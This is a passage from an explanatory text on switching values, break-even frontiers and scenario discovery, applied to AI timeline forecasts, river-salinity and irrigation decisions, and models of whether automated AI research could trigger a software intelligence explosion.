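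A 60-billion-fold error delays the superexponential forecast by only 15 months but the exponential one by more than 13 years. This difference probably explains the Reddit user's results. The superexponential draws stayed early and produced the peak in 2026, but they made up slightly less than half of the total, so the median fell among the draws delayed by years. If they had made up slightly more than half, the median would have fallen among the early dates. When a distribution has two separate clusters, a small change in their weights can move the median a long way.

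### The reply, and what the test revealed

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) accepts the mathematics but rejects how the test changed the input. It argues that if doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, a system with a much shorter time horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. Lowering the starting horizon should therefore shift the whole curve to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes.

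By the formula above, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds would then have to be about 16 years, and the curve would take about 160 years to climb back to 15 minutes, delaying the forecast by that long. If the doubling time stayed fixed, the same change to the starting horizon would delay the forecast by 15 months. The gap is smaller for an ordinary error, such as halving the starting horizon, which adds about 1.6 months if the doubling time stays fixed and 5 months if it changes with the horizon.

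The reply is right that these two inputs belong together, because changing one while holding the other fixed contradicts the reason for using the curve. The published forecast was unaffected because it used a starting horizon of 15 minutes in every draw. But anyone who used the code to test the starting horizon would have found a nearly unlimited margin, which came from the form of the equation.

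The reply doesn't show that the curve is correct. AI Futures Project gives two main arguments for superexponential growth. First, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and only faster-than-exponential growth can reach that in a finite time. Second, long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so progress on some long tasks should carry over to others. Neither argument determines the value of d. When Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, estimated how hard different doublings would be, his answers implied a d of 0.93 between hours and weeks and 0.7 between weeks and years. For the ten doublings in the table, a d of 0.93 gives 33 months and a d of 0.7 gives 15.

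The critique also fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's data. They matched the past data about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The choice of curve therefore mattered far more than the starting horizon. Yet the original model used d = 0.9 in every superexponential draw, so its spread of dates left out uncertainty about one of its most important inputs.

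Another extreme test in the critique revealed a clear error. The model included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, starting at about 1.1 in 2025. When titotal ran the model backwards in time, the multiplier fell below 1, which would mean AI tools had once slowed research down. AI Futures Project traced this to a bug that gave a multiplier of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing it made the median arrival date nine months later.

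Lifland's median for this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 once the authors added the other corrections that titotal and a second critic prompted, and a few smaller ones of their own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The corrections would have made false a claim that the median falls before 2028. The group's broader claim, that 2027 was a plausible year, arguably still holds, but it has no exact switching value because nobody specified how likely a year must be to count as plausible.

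### The later AI Futures models

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced this model with the *AI Futures Model*, which covers the path from coding automation to superintelligence. Readers can change the inputs on its website and see the new forecast. Its first milestone is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed AI would help less before that point.

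Readers can use the website to search for switching values by trial and error. A reader who set d to 1, so that the time horizon grew exponentially with the resources behind it, got a forecast of 2042 for an automated coder. Lifland's median at the time was early 2032 and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's was late 2029, so a conclusion such as "before 2035" depended heavily on d being below 1.

Several inputs changed within months. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. His median moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. In a plain exponential model with a four-month doubling time, Kokotajlo's lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months,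 because a threefold reduction removes 1.58 doublings.

By August, AI Futures Project considered it unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It now gives uplift the most weight. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, so

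time to automated coder = 5 × log2(19 / 1) = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. For the rule "before 2029", the switching value of today's uplift is about 1.34, and estimates of the uplift fall on both sides of it. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks are too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, which the forecasters suspect is an overestimate.

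All three methods give similar dates, which AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges it may have leaned towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

Judgment can also change a conclusion after the model has run. In August, the model's output for a third forecaster was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He thought that was too confident and lowered it to 60% in his own forecast, which took it below the threshold in the rule "at least two-thirds likely by January 2030".

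### Progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario

A simpler check compares actual progress with the pace described in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project estimates that if progress continues at 75% of that pace, an automated coder will arrive in mid-2027, and that at 60% it will arrive in early 2028. The calculation takes the time between the scenario's publication, at 2025.25, and its automated coder, at 2027.0, and divides it by the pace:

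arrival = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace

The formula gives 2027.6 for a pace of 75% and 2028.2 for a pace of 60%, in line with the published dates. The switching value for "before 2028" is a pace of 1.75 / 2.75, or about 64%.

The group estimates the actual pace at roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it includes and how it combines them. That whole range is above the switching value of 64%, but the low end is close to it. In April the group used about 65%, but it has since changed its method, partly by dropping some old predictions from the comparison. The result also depends on the milestone. The scenario's superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding standard, arrives in March 2027. Using that date raises the switching value to about 70%, the bottom of the estimated range.

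Since August, AI Futures Project has also specified that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible. A deliberate slowdown could therefore delay an automated coder past 2028 without contradicting them.

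## Combinations of inputs and threshold plots

A switching value assumes that every other input is right. In the arrival-time example, the claim that a 167-hour time horizon arrives before the end of 2027 fails if the doubling time D alone rises by 39%, or if the starting horizon H0 alone falls by 65%. It also fails if two smaller errors occur together, with D rising by 22%, to 160 days, and H0 falling by 31%, to 8.3 hours.

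METR's own figures include such a pair. Its January interval for D goes up to 161 days, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Neither value reverses the conclusion alone, but together they give

arrival time = 161 × log2(167 / 7.18) = 731 days

That is early February 2028, 37 days after the deadline.

### The break-even frontier

The break-even frontier is the set of all combinations of inputs at which the conclusion changes. In the example, these are the pairs of D and H0 for which the target arrives exactly on day 694:

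D × log2(167 / H0) = 694

Dividing by D and undoing the logarithm gives

H0 = 167 × 2^(−694 / D)

For any doubling time, this is the lowest starting horizon that still meets the deadline.

| Doubling time (D) | Change from baseline | H0 on the frontier | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 days | −16% | 2.1 hours | −82% |
| 131 days | none | 4.2 hours | −65% |
| 160 days | +22% | 8.3 hours | −31% |
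| 183 days | +39% | 12.0 hours | none |
| 200 days | +53% | 15.1 hours | +26% |

On a chart with D on the horizontal axis and H0 on the vertical, the frontier rises from left to right. The target arrives in time at points above the frontier and late at points below it. The baseline, at 131 days and 12 hours, is above the frontier. The two single-input switching values are the points on the frontier directly to the right of the baseline, where D is 183 days, and directly below it, where H0 is 4.2 hours. If D rises and H0 falls together, a smaller change in each is enough to reach the frontier.

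The first and last rows show that one input can offset the other. With a doubling time of 200 days, the claim can still be true, but only if Opus 4.6 started from about 15 hours.

### Types of threshold plot

A threshold plot shows which side of a switching value or frontier each input value lies on. The simplest kind plots the output against one input and marks the threshold. In the example, arrival time against D is a straight line that crosses the 694-day threshold at D = 183. But the chart does not show the inputs it holds fixed. If H0, one of those inputs, were 8.3 hours, the line would be steeper and cross that threshold at D = 160.

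The same kind of chart can compare several options. *Assessing the Feasibility of Managed Aquifer Recharge for Irrigation under Uncertainty* (Arshad, Guillaume and Ross, 2014) plots the net value of three ways to store irrigation water against the cost of pumping. Two of the lines cross, so the better of those two options depends on the pumping cost. The third option is worse than both at every cost shown, so it has no switching value on this chart.

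A two-input region map colours each point by its side of the frontier, so an arrival one day late gets the same colour as one ten years late. The size of each region also depends on where the axes end. If D runs from 100 to 200 days and H0 from 4 to 20 hours, late arrivals fill 23% of the map. Extending the D axis to 300 days raises that to 59% but doesn't make the forecast any less likely to be right.

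A contour map adds lines for other values of the output. At a starting horizon of 12 hours, the line for arrival at the end of 2027 is at D = 183 days and the line for the end of 2028 is at 279 days. Because these lines are far apart, a small overshoot in D means a short delay. Analysts can also draw contours for a choice, such as the best length of time to delay a launch. Like a region map, though, a contour map doesn't show how likely any pair of inputs is, and it holds all other inputs fixed. In the example, doubling the target to 334 hours would double every H0 on the frontier, so at 131 days the minimum would rise from 4.2 to 8.5 hours.

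With a Monte Carlo model, the analyst can instead chart the share of draws on each side of the threshold. If D and H0 vary independently, with the log-normal distributions from the previous section and σ = 0.25 for D, the target arrives before 2028 in about 87% of draws, compared with 91% when only D varies. This chart accounts for how likely the input values are, but it does not show which inputs caused the late draws.

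### Searching for the nearest combination

No chart can show a frontier for twenty inputs at once. The analyst can still search for the combination closest to the baseline that changes the conclusion. As a formula, the task is to

minimise the distance from the baseline to x, subject to the conclusion changing at x

Here x is a full set of input values. A computer tries many sets and, among those that change the conclusion, looks for the one closest to the original values.

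The answer depends on how the analyst measures distance. Euclidean distance, a common choice, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the inputs. The changes first need a common unit, because D is in days and H0 is in hours. The table gives the nearest point in the example for different units. The last two rows use standard deviations of the inputs' logarithms. The standard deviation for H0 is 0.50, which matches the previous section's range of 4.5 to 32 hours.

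| Unit for each change | Nearest D | Nearest H0 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of baseline | 171 days (+31%) | 10.0 hours (−16%) |
| Logarithm | 176 days (+34%) | 10.8 hours (−10%) |
| Standard deviations, 0.25 for D | 164 days (+25%) | 8.9 hours (−26%) |
| Standard deviations, 0.10 for D | 144 days (+10%) | 5.9 hours (−51%) |

Every pair is on the same frontier. Percentages and logarithms treat a 10% error in D as about as serious as a 10% error in H0, so most of the change falls on D, which affects the arrival date more. The last row uses the spread implied by METR's interval for D, which makes a large error in D very unlikely, so most of the change falls on H0. An analyst deciding which input to measure better would get opposite answers from the second and fourth rows.

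Measuring distance in standard deviations helps relate it to probability. With a standard deviation of 0.25 for D, the switching value for D alone is 1.33 standard deviations from the baseline, the one for H0 alone is 2.08, and the nearest combination is 1.08. If the frontier were straight and the inputs independent, a distance of 1.08 would put 14% of draws on the far side. The frontier curves slightly, and the actual share is 13%.

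For a straight frontier and independent inputs, the nearest distance d follows from the single-input distances d1, d2 and so on:

1 / d² = 1 / d1² + 1 / d2² + …

The chance of reversing a conclusion can grow quickly as inputs are added. Suppose a model has ten inputs, each with a switching value three standard deviations from its baseline. Each input has about a 0.1% chance of reversing the conclusion on its own. But the nearest combination that reverses it is only 3 / √10 = 0.95 standard deviations away, with each input off by 0.3 standard deviations. When all ten inputs vary at once, the chance of a reversal is about 17%.

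### Management option rank equivalence

Environmental modellers developed this kind of search for models with many uncertain inputs. Ravalico, Dandy and Maier (2010) apply it in *Management Option Rank Equivalence (MORE)* to models that rank options for managing something, such as a river. They call the frontier the rank-equivalence boundary because two options tie there.

The method starts from the model's calibrated inputs and rescales each input so its allowed range runs from 0 to 1. It then searches for the boundary points with the smallest and largest Euclidean distance from the starting point. The ranking can't change at distances below the smallest and must change at distances above the largest. Between the two, whether it changes depends on which inputs move and in which direction. The search uses a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly combines and randomly alters its best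 candidates, because simpler methods can get stuck on a boundary with a complicated shape.

In *MORE Sensitivity Analysis of the MSM-BIGMOD River Murray Flow and Salinity Model*, the same researchers tested a choice between two sites for a scheme to keep salt out of an Australian river. The upstream site lowered a measure of peak salinity by 21 units and the downstream site by 16, so the upstream site ranked first. They varied 18 inputs, which scaled water travel times and storage along nine stretches of river. Each input had a baseline of 1 and could range from 0.1 to 10.

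The nearest tie was at a distance of 0.783 and the farthest at 3.453. More than 99% of the possible combinations fell between those distances, where the ranking could go either way. If all 18 inputs change equally, each changes by 0.783 / √18 = 0.185 at the nearest tie. Ravalico and colleagues conclude that the upstream site stays ahead while every input is within 18.5% of its original value. However, 0.185 is a share of the tested range, which is 9.9 wide, so each input could rise from 1 to about 2.8, which is about ten times the change they state.

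The three best runs of the genetic algorithm found nearest ties at distances of 0.783, 0.931 and 0.951. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the closest tie, so every run may have missed one closer than 0.783.

Reporting only the nearest point can also hide others that are almost as near. *Rank-Equivalence Method for Sensitivity Analysis of an Integrated Model*, an early test on a model of Australia's Namoi River, found several solutions that were about equally good but changed the inputs in different ways. A later variant called POMORE returns a set of points instead. It keeps a point if no other point on the boundary needs a smaller change in one input without a larger change in another. In the arrival-time example, that set is the entire boundary between the two single-input switching values, from 131 days and 4.2 hours to 183 days and 12 hours. POMORE also doesn't require a common unit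 for the inputs, but someone still has to decide which points matter.

*MORE and POMORE sensitivity analysis of salt interception schemes* (Ravalico, Maier and Dandy, 2009) applied both methods to a planned upgrade of one salt interception scheme, with 77 uncertain inputs. Its results put the nearest tie at 6.3% of the greatest possible distance, but its abstract gives 37.5%. The first figure suggests a fragile decision and the second a fairly robust one, so the paper isn't good evidence for either conclusion.

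### Crossover points

A crossover point is a combination of inputs at which two options have equal value, so it lies on the break-even frontier. *Robust discrimination between uncertain management alternatives by iterative reflection* (Guillaume, Arshad and colleagues, 2016) uses crossover points when analysts can't say in advance how uncertain each input is. A computer finds a combination that would change the recommendation, and the analyst then judges whether it could happen.

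Arshad and colleagues tried this approach on a cotton farm in the Namoi valley. The farm could store 200 megalitres of floodwater in open dams, where 40% would evaporate, or let it soak through a basin into the ground, where only 5% would be lost. The basin costs more to build and the water has to be pumped back up, but the basin was still 11% more valuable.

The analysis first varied one input at a time, then 11 inputs together. The joint search set the lowest and highest values of concern for each input, measured how far the input moved towards its limit, and minimised the largest of these moves. The table shows four of the inputs, in Australian dollars.

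| Input | Baseline | Crossover alone | Crossover together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping cost per megalitre | $35 | $53.63 (+53%) | $37.22 (+6%) |
| Basin building cost per megalitre | $363 | $466.69 (+29%) | $393.82 (+8%) |
| Cotton price per bale | $538 | $475.64 (−12%) | $532.30 (−1%) |
| Water lost underground | 5% | 11% | 6% |

The basin looks safe if only pumping costs rise, but a 6% rise is enough if the other inputs also get slightly worse. Each input in the table moves only about 1.2% of the way to its limit, because the distance measure spreads the change evenly as a share of each input's range. The limits therefore have a large effect on the result. The highest pumping cost of concern was $225, so an increase of $2.22 is about 1.2% of the way there. If the limit were $50, the same increase would be 15% of the way.

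The published figures show no change in evaporation, the rate at which water soaks in, or basin maintenance. Arshad and colleagues treat the last two as especially worrying because their crossover values equal their baselines. Rounding is a more likely explanation for the match, since moving maintenance 1.2% of the way to its limit would raise it from 10% to only about 10.4%, which rounds to 10%.

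In *Crossover point scenarios*, Guillaume recommends repeating the process. A surprising crossover point may lead the analyst to change the limits, the model or even the options, and then search again.

### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery looks for whole regions of inputs in which a plan fails, whereas a nearest-point search gives isolated points on the frontier. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the approach in their 2010 paper *Thinking Inside the Box*. Bryant (2009) explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* that it is meant to show decision-makers which future conditions they should hedge against.

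The analyst runs the model many times with inputs spread across wide ranges and labels each run a success or a failure. An algorithm then searches for a "box", a set of ranges for a few inputs, that contains many failures and few successes. The most common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the range of one input, choosing the cut that most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs.

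Analysts judge a box by its density (the share of runs inside it that fail) and its coverage (the share of all failures that it contains). Raising one usually lowers the other. Analysts also prefer a box that involves few inputs, because it is easier to understand. If D is equally likely to take any value from 100 to 200 days, and H0 any value from 4 to 20 hours, the target arrives late in 23% of runs. Two possible boxes then compare as follows.

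| Box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| D above 160 days and H0 below 10 hours | 96% | 63% |
| D above 150 days and H0 below 12 hours | 78% | 85% |

The first box describes failure reliably but misses more than a third of the failures. The second catches most of them but with more false alarms. No box can match the late region exactly, because a box's sides are parallel to the axes and the frontier runs diagonally.

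EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* demonstrates PRIM on Bryant and Lempert's original data. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), a slide presentation, examines how consistently PRIM selects the same inputs in an energy example with nine uncertain inputs. When PRIM was rerun on resampled data, the price of biomass helped define the box in 70% of cases if the new box had to match the original's coverage, and in 100% if it had to match the original's density. The four least frequent inputs still appeared in 50% and 80% of cases, respectively. Since even these appear so often, some of them may be there by chance, and the slides list overfitting among PRIM's drawbacks.

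Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) raise another problem in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*. PRIM makes the best available cut at each step, so it can settle on a box when a different series of cuts would have led to a better one.

Scenario discovery is useful when people disagree about the probabilities, because the ranges can be wide and neutral. For the same reason, density and coverage aren't forecasts. In the example, 23% of runs are late if every pair of values in the ranges is equally likely, compared with 13% under the log-normal distributions used earlier.

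### When errors go together

A combination of inputs can be close to the baseline and still be implausible. In the Namoi study, higher energy prices would raise the costs of both pumping and building the basin, so those two changes could easily happen together. The nearest crossover also requires cotton prices to fall, which Arshad and colleagues thought unlikely because they expected demand to grow and water to become scarcer in competing countries. They also thought all the inputs were unlikely to change at once.

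In the arrival-time example, the errors in H0 and D are probably correlated in the harmful direction, because both inputs come from METR's measurements of recent models. If those measurements are too high, the true H0 is lower than estimated, and the true D is longer because past growth was slower than it looked.

As a rough calculation, suppose the trend since 2023 is a straight line covering 7.5 doublings, and only its last point is too high. The claim then fails when H0 falls to about 6.5 hours, because the lower H0 also lengthens D to about 148 days. If D stayed fixed, H0 could fall to 4.2 hours before the claim failed. METR fits its line through many models, so an error in the last one alone would affect D less than this calculation assumes.

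To include such links in the distance, let a be the increase in D and b the decrease in H0, both in standard deviations of their logarithms. If ρ is the correlation between a and b, then

distance² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

A positive ρ means that long doubling times tend to come with low starting horizons. The next table uses standard deviations of 0.25 for D and 0.50 for H0.

| ρ | Nearest point on the frontier | Distance | Share of draws that arrive late |
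|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 161 days, 8.4 hours | 0.89 | 18% |
| 0 | 164 days, 8.9 hours | 1.08 | 13% |
| −0.5 | 172 days, 10.1 hours | 1.48 | 6% |

The baselines and spreads are the same in every row, but the chance of a late arrival is three times as high in the first row as in the last. With a correlation of −0.9, the pair in the middle row would be 3.4 standard deviations away, even though neither value is unusual alone. An analyst who doesn't know the correlation can run the search with several values of ρ. The claim "at least 80% likely before 2028" holds in all three rows, but only narrowly in the first.

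## Thresholds for self-accelerating AI research

The 167-hour target and the end-of-2027 deadline were both chosen, but in models of AI systems that do AI research, the equations determine the threshold between self-sustaining acceleration and fading progress.

### The feedback loop

AI companies improve their software by finding better algorithms, data and training methods. If AI systems do this research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find further improvements. Diminishing returns slow this feedback loop, since the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more effort.

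Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines which of these two forces is stronger. In a software intelligence explosion, the loop is stronger, so AI progress keeps accelerating even with fixed computing hardware and human staff.

The usual measure of the balance is the returns to research effort, r. It is the number of times that software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Suppose a company has done 100 units of research so far, and AI systems now do all its research at 100 units a year. After one year, its cumulative input has doubled to 200. What happens next depends on r:

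- If r is 1, the software is now twice as efficient, so the same chips do 200 units a year. The next doubling, from 200 to 400, takes another 12 months.
- If r is 0.83, efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^0.83, or 1.78. The chips do 178 units a year, and the next doubling takes 13.5 months.
- If r is 1.89, efficiency has risen by a factor of 3.7. The next doubling takes 6.5 months.

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink geometrically, as they do in the superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* model, and their sum never exceeds a fixed limit. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

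The same relationship gives the pace of progress at any later point. If software has become A times as efficient as it was when AI took over the research, then

pace = starting pace × A^((r − 1) / r)

This formula assumes that chips and staff stay fixed and that many researchers can work in parallel without duplicating each other's work.

### A threshold that nobody chose

The threshold is r = 1 because the exponent in the formula changes sign there, so an analyst who wants a different threshold has to argue for a different equation.

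When r is just above 1, progress accelerates very slowly. With r at 1.01, software would have to become 10^101 times as efficient before the pace of progress rose tenfold, and it would reach its physical limits long before that. If those limits allowed a millionfold improvement, an invented figure, the pace would rise tenfold before software reached them only if r were at least 1.2. The switching value of r is therefore 1 for the claim that progress accelerates, but higher for the claim that it becomes ten times faster, by an amount that depends on how much room for improvement is left.

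The equations also treat the loop as continuous, with no delay between an improvement and its use in research. Toby Ord examines this assumption in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the generation time, the time to go once around the loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each round took at least a month, for example, there could be no more than 12 rounds a year. As long as each round brought a finite improvement, efficiency could never become infinite, although it might still grow faster than exponentially. Ord argues that researchers have neglected this middle class of growth. Because such growth is possible, the condition for acceleration can differ from the condition for a mathematical explosion.

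### Published estimates of r

When software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. If both triple every year, r is 1. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past data, before AI systems do all the research, provided the relationship still holds afterwards.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the main estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied language models and computer vision in 2025. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r for computer vision in the same year, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

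| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval or range | Includes 1? | Change needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Yes | +20% |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Yes | −17% |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Yes | −21% |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | No | −47% |

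Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is close to 1. Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 with no central estimate. Language models, the field most like today's AI research, thus have the highest r, but that estimate comes from a period when companies were also using far more computing power every year. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue without that growth.

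In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI systems did all the research, r stayed within the range of central estimates (1.2 to 1.9) and no other bottleneck appeared.

### Two conditions instead of one

Using a single r means treating all research effort as interchangeable, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could do the work of a leading AI scientist. His model divides AI research into many tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks AI systems can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work they do per unit of computing power on those tasks.

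Neither broad automation nor abundant computing power is enough alone. Suppose AI systems can do half of all research tasks. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits total output. With Tadepalli's baseline for how easily tasks replace each other, even unlimited computing power would multiply research output by at most 5.9, because people would still have to do the other half. Now suppose AI systems can do nearly all the tasks, but a company's chips supply only as much work as its staff. Output can then at most double, however many more tasks AI systems learn, because the same chips have to cover them all.

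A software intelligence explosion in this model therefore requires two returns to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The efficiency returns are r, applied to the cost of running AI systems instead of training them. The capability returns are how many times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. The table lists the six inputs. Growth rates are in logarithmic units per year, so 0.69 means doubling every year.

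| Input | Symbol | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency on fixed tasks | g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth in research labour | g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in the time horizon | g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tail index of task lengths | k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

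The efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. For the numerator of the capability returns, Tadepalli starts with the growth rate of 1.93 implied by METR's 131-day doubling time. He keeps only the 46% of that growth that he attributes to software, since computing power is fixed in the scenario. He then uses the tail index to convert a longer time horizon into a larger share of automated work. With a tail index of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The capability returns come to 3.45.

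Both conditions hold at baseline, one narrowly and the other comfortably. Tadepalli then runs a Monte Carlo model with 200,000 draws of the six inputs.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% is a share of draws from distributions that he chose to span the published evidence, most of which describes past AI development. He warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion.

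An explosion requires the smaller of the two returns to exceed 1. The smaller return is 1.07 at baseline, but its median across the draws is 0.99. The efficiency returns also have a median of 1.07, but in some draws where they exceed 1, the capability returns don't. The condition is therefore met at baseline but in fewer than half of the draws, so the answer depends on whether the rule tests the baseline or requires most draws to pass. With 200,000 draws, the simulation error in that share is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so more draws wouldn't raise it above half. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07, given how poor the data are.

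The capability returns differ more, with a baseline of 3.45 and a median of 2.01, because some baselines are far from the middle of their ranges. For instance, the elasticity has a baseline of 0.61, but its draws are spread evenly between 0 and 0.83, so half are below 0.42. Measuring the margin from the baseline alone therefore makes the capability condition look safer than it does across the draws.

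### Switching values in Tadepalli's model

Tadepalli gives a switching value only for the efficiency returns, which he says would have to fall by about 6%. The table's values for each input are calculated from his rounded baselines, so the first row shows 7%.

| Input | Switching value | Margin | Inside its range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 0.86 | −7% | Yes |
| Growth in research labour | 0.92 | +7% | Yes |
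| Growth in the time horizon | 0.56 | −71% | No |
| Software share | 0.13 | −71% | No |
| Tail index | 0.38 | −71% | No |
| Elasticity between tasks | None | None | No |

The values in the first two rows reverse the efficiency condition, and the other rows concern the capability condition. Faster growth in research labour counts against an explosion because it means past progress took more effort. The elasticity has no switching value because the capability returns would be 1.35 even if the elasticity were zero, its lowest possible value.

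Taken one at a time, then, no input that affects only the capability condition can reverse it within its range. Three of them together can. With a tail index of 0.85, a software share of 0.35 and an elasticity of 0.3, the capability returns are

(0.85 × 0.35 × 1.93) / (0.7 × 0.86) = 0.95

All three values are inside their ranges in Tadepalli's distributions, where 38% of draws have a tail index that low, 10% have a software share that low and 36% have an elasticity that low. These values are one of many combinations that a nearest-combination search could find. Together, those combinations explain why the capability condition fails in 15% of draws.

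The estimate of the tail index is especially doubtful. Tadepalli drew on 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, but he fit only the 15 that took more than four hours. When he starts the fit at one hour instead, the index drops from 1.31 to 0.52. The longest task took 18.5 hours, so applying the estimate to projects that last weeks or months also requires assuming that the same pattern continues.

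Efficiency growth matters most for the overall result. Tadepalli estimates that learning its true value would remove 45% of the variance in whether a draw produces an explosion. His baseline of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, and the last column shows the efficiency returns that each estimate alone would give.

| What the estimate measures | Growth per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
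|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of running models at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Falling computing power needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Falling computing power needed for image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The conclusion depends on the weights, which are a judgement. If all four estimates had equal weight, efficiency growth would be 0.79 and the efficiency returns 0.92, and the baseline would not meet the condition. It meets the condition only if the first estimate has a weight of at least 38%, with the rest shared equally among the other three. Tadepalli gives the first estimate 50% because it is the only one that measures the cost of running AI systems, although it covers few models and a short period.

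Hans Gundlach and colleagues give the lowest estimate. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on the amount of computing power. That leaves a factor of only 2.6 for improvements that work equally well at any scale. If past progress relied this heavily on growing computing power, much of it might not continue with fixed hardware. But companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more chips every year. With fixed hardware, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

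The denominator is also debatable. If research input includes computing power for experiments as well as staff, it grows at about 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and the efficiency returns fall to 0.80. Tadepalli treats this as the top of his range because his model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers.

He also suggests that a government wanting to rule out an explosion could cap efficiency growth. At baseline, efficiency growth would have to fall by about 6%, which is small only because the baseline is close to the threshold. If efficiency growth is 2.02, the top of his range, it would have to fall by 57%.

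### Whether experiments hold research back

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Tadepalli's model leaves this out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, make it the central question. They imagine that an AI system can fully replace human researchers, while the computing power available for experiments stays fixed. Software quality A then improves at the rate

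change in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here F is effective research effort, which combines computing power for experiments with human or AI labour. The exponent φ describes how existing quality affects further progress, λ allows for duplicated effort, and θ is a constant. The condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour.

| Elasticity between computing power and labour | Condition for an explosion |
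|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

The first condition is the same as r > 1, because r equals λ / (1 − φ) in this notation. It applies when extra labour can make up for missing experiments, for example by choosing more carefully which ones to run. The second condition requires r to exceed 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computing power in research. In one estimate Tadepalli uses, computing power accounts for roughly two thirds of research spending. If γ were two thirds, r would have to exceed 3.

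The third condition is much harder to meet. When the elasticity is below 1, fixed computing power limits effective research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then accelerate only if φ is above 1, in which case it would also accelerate with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. The elasticity therefore has its own switching value at 1, and crossing it changes the condition r must satisfy.

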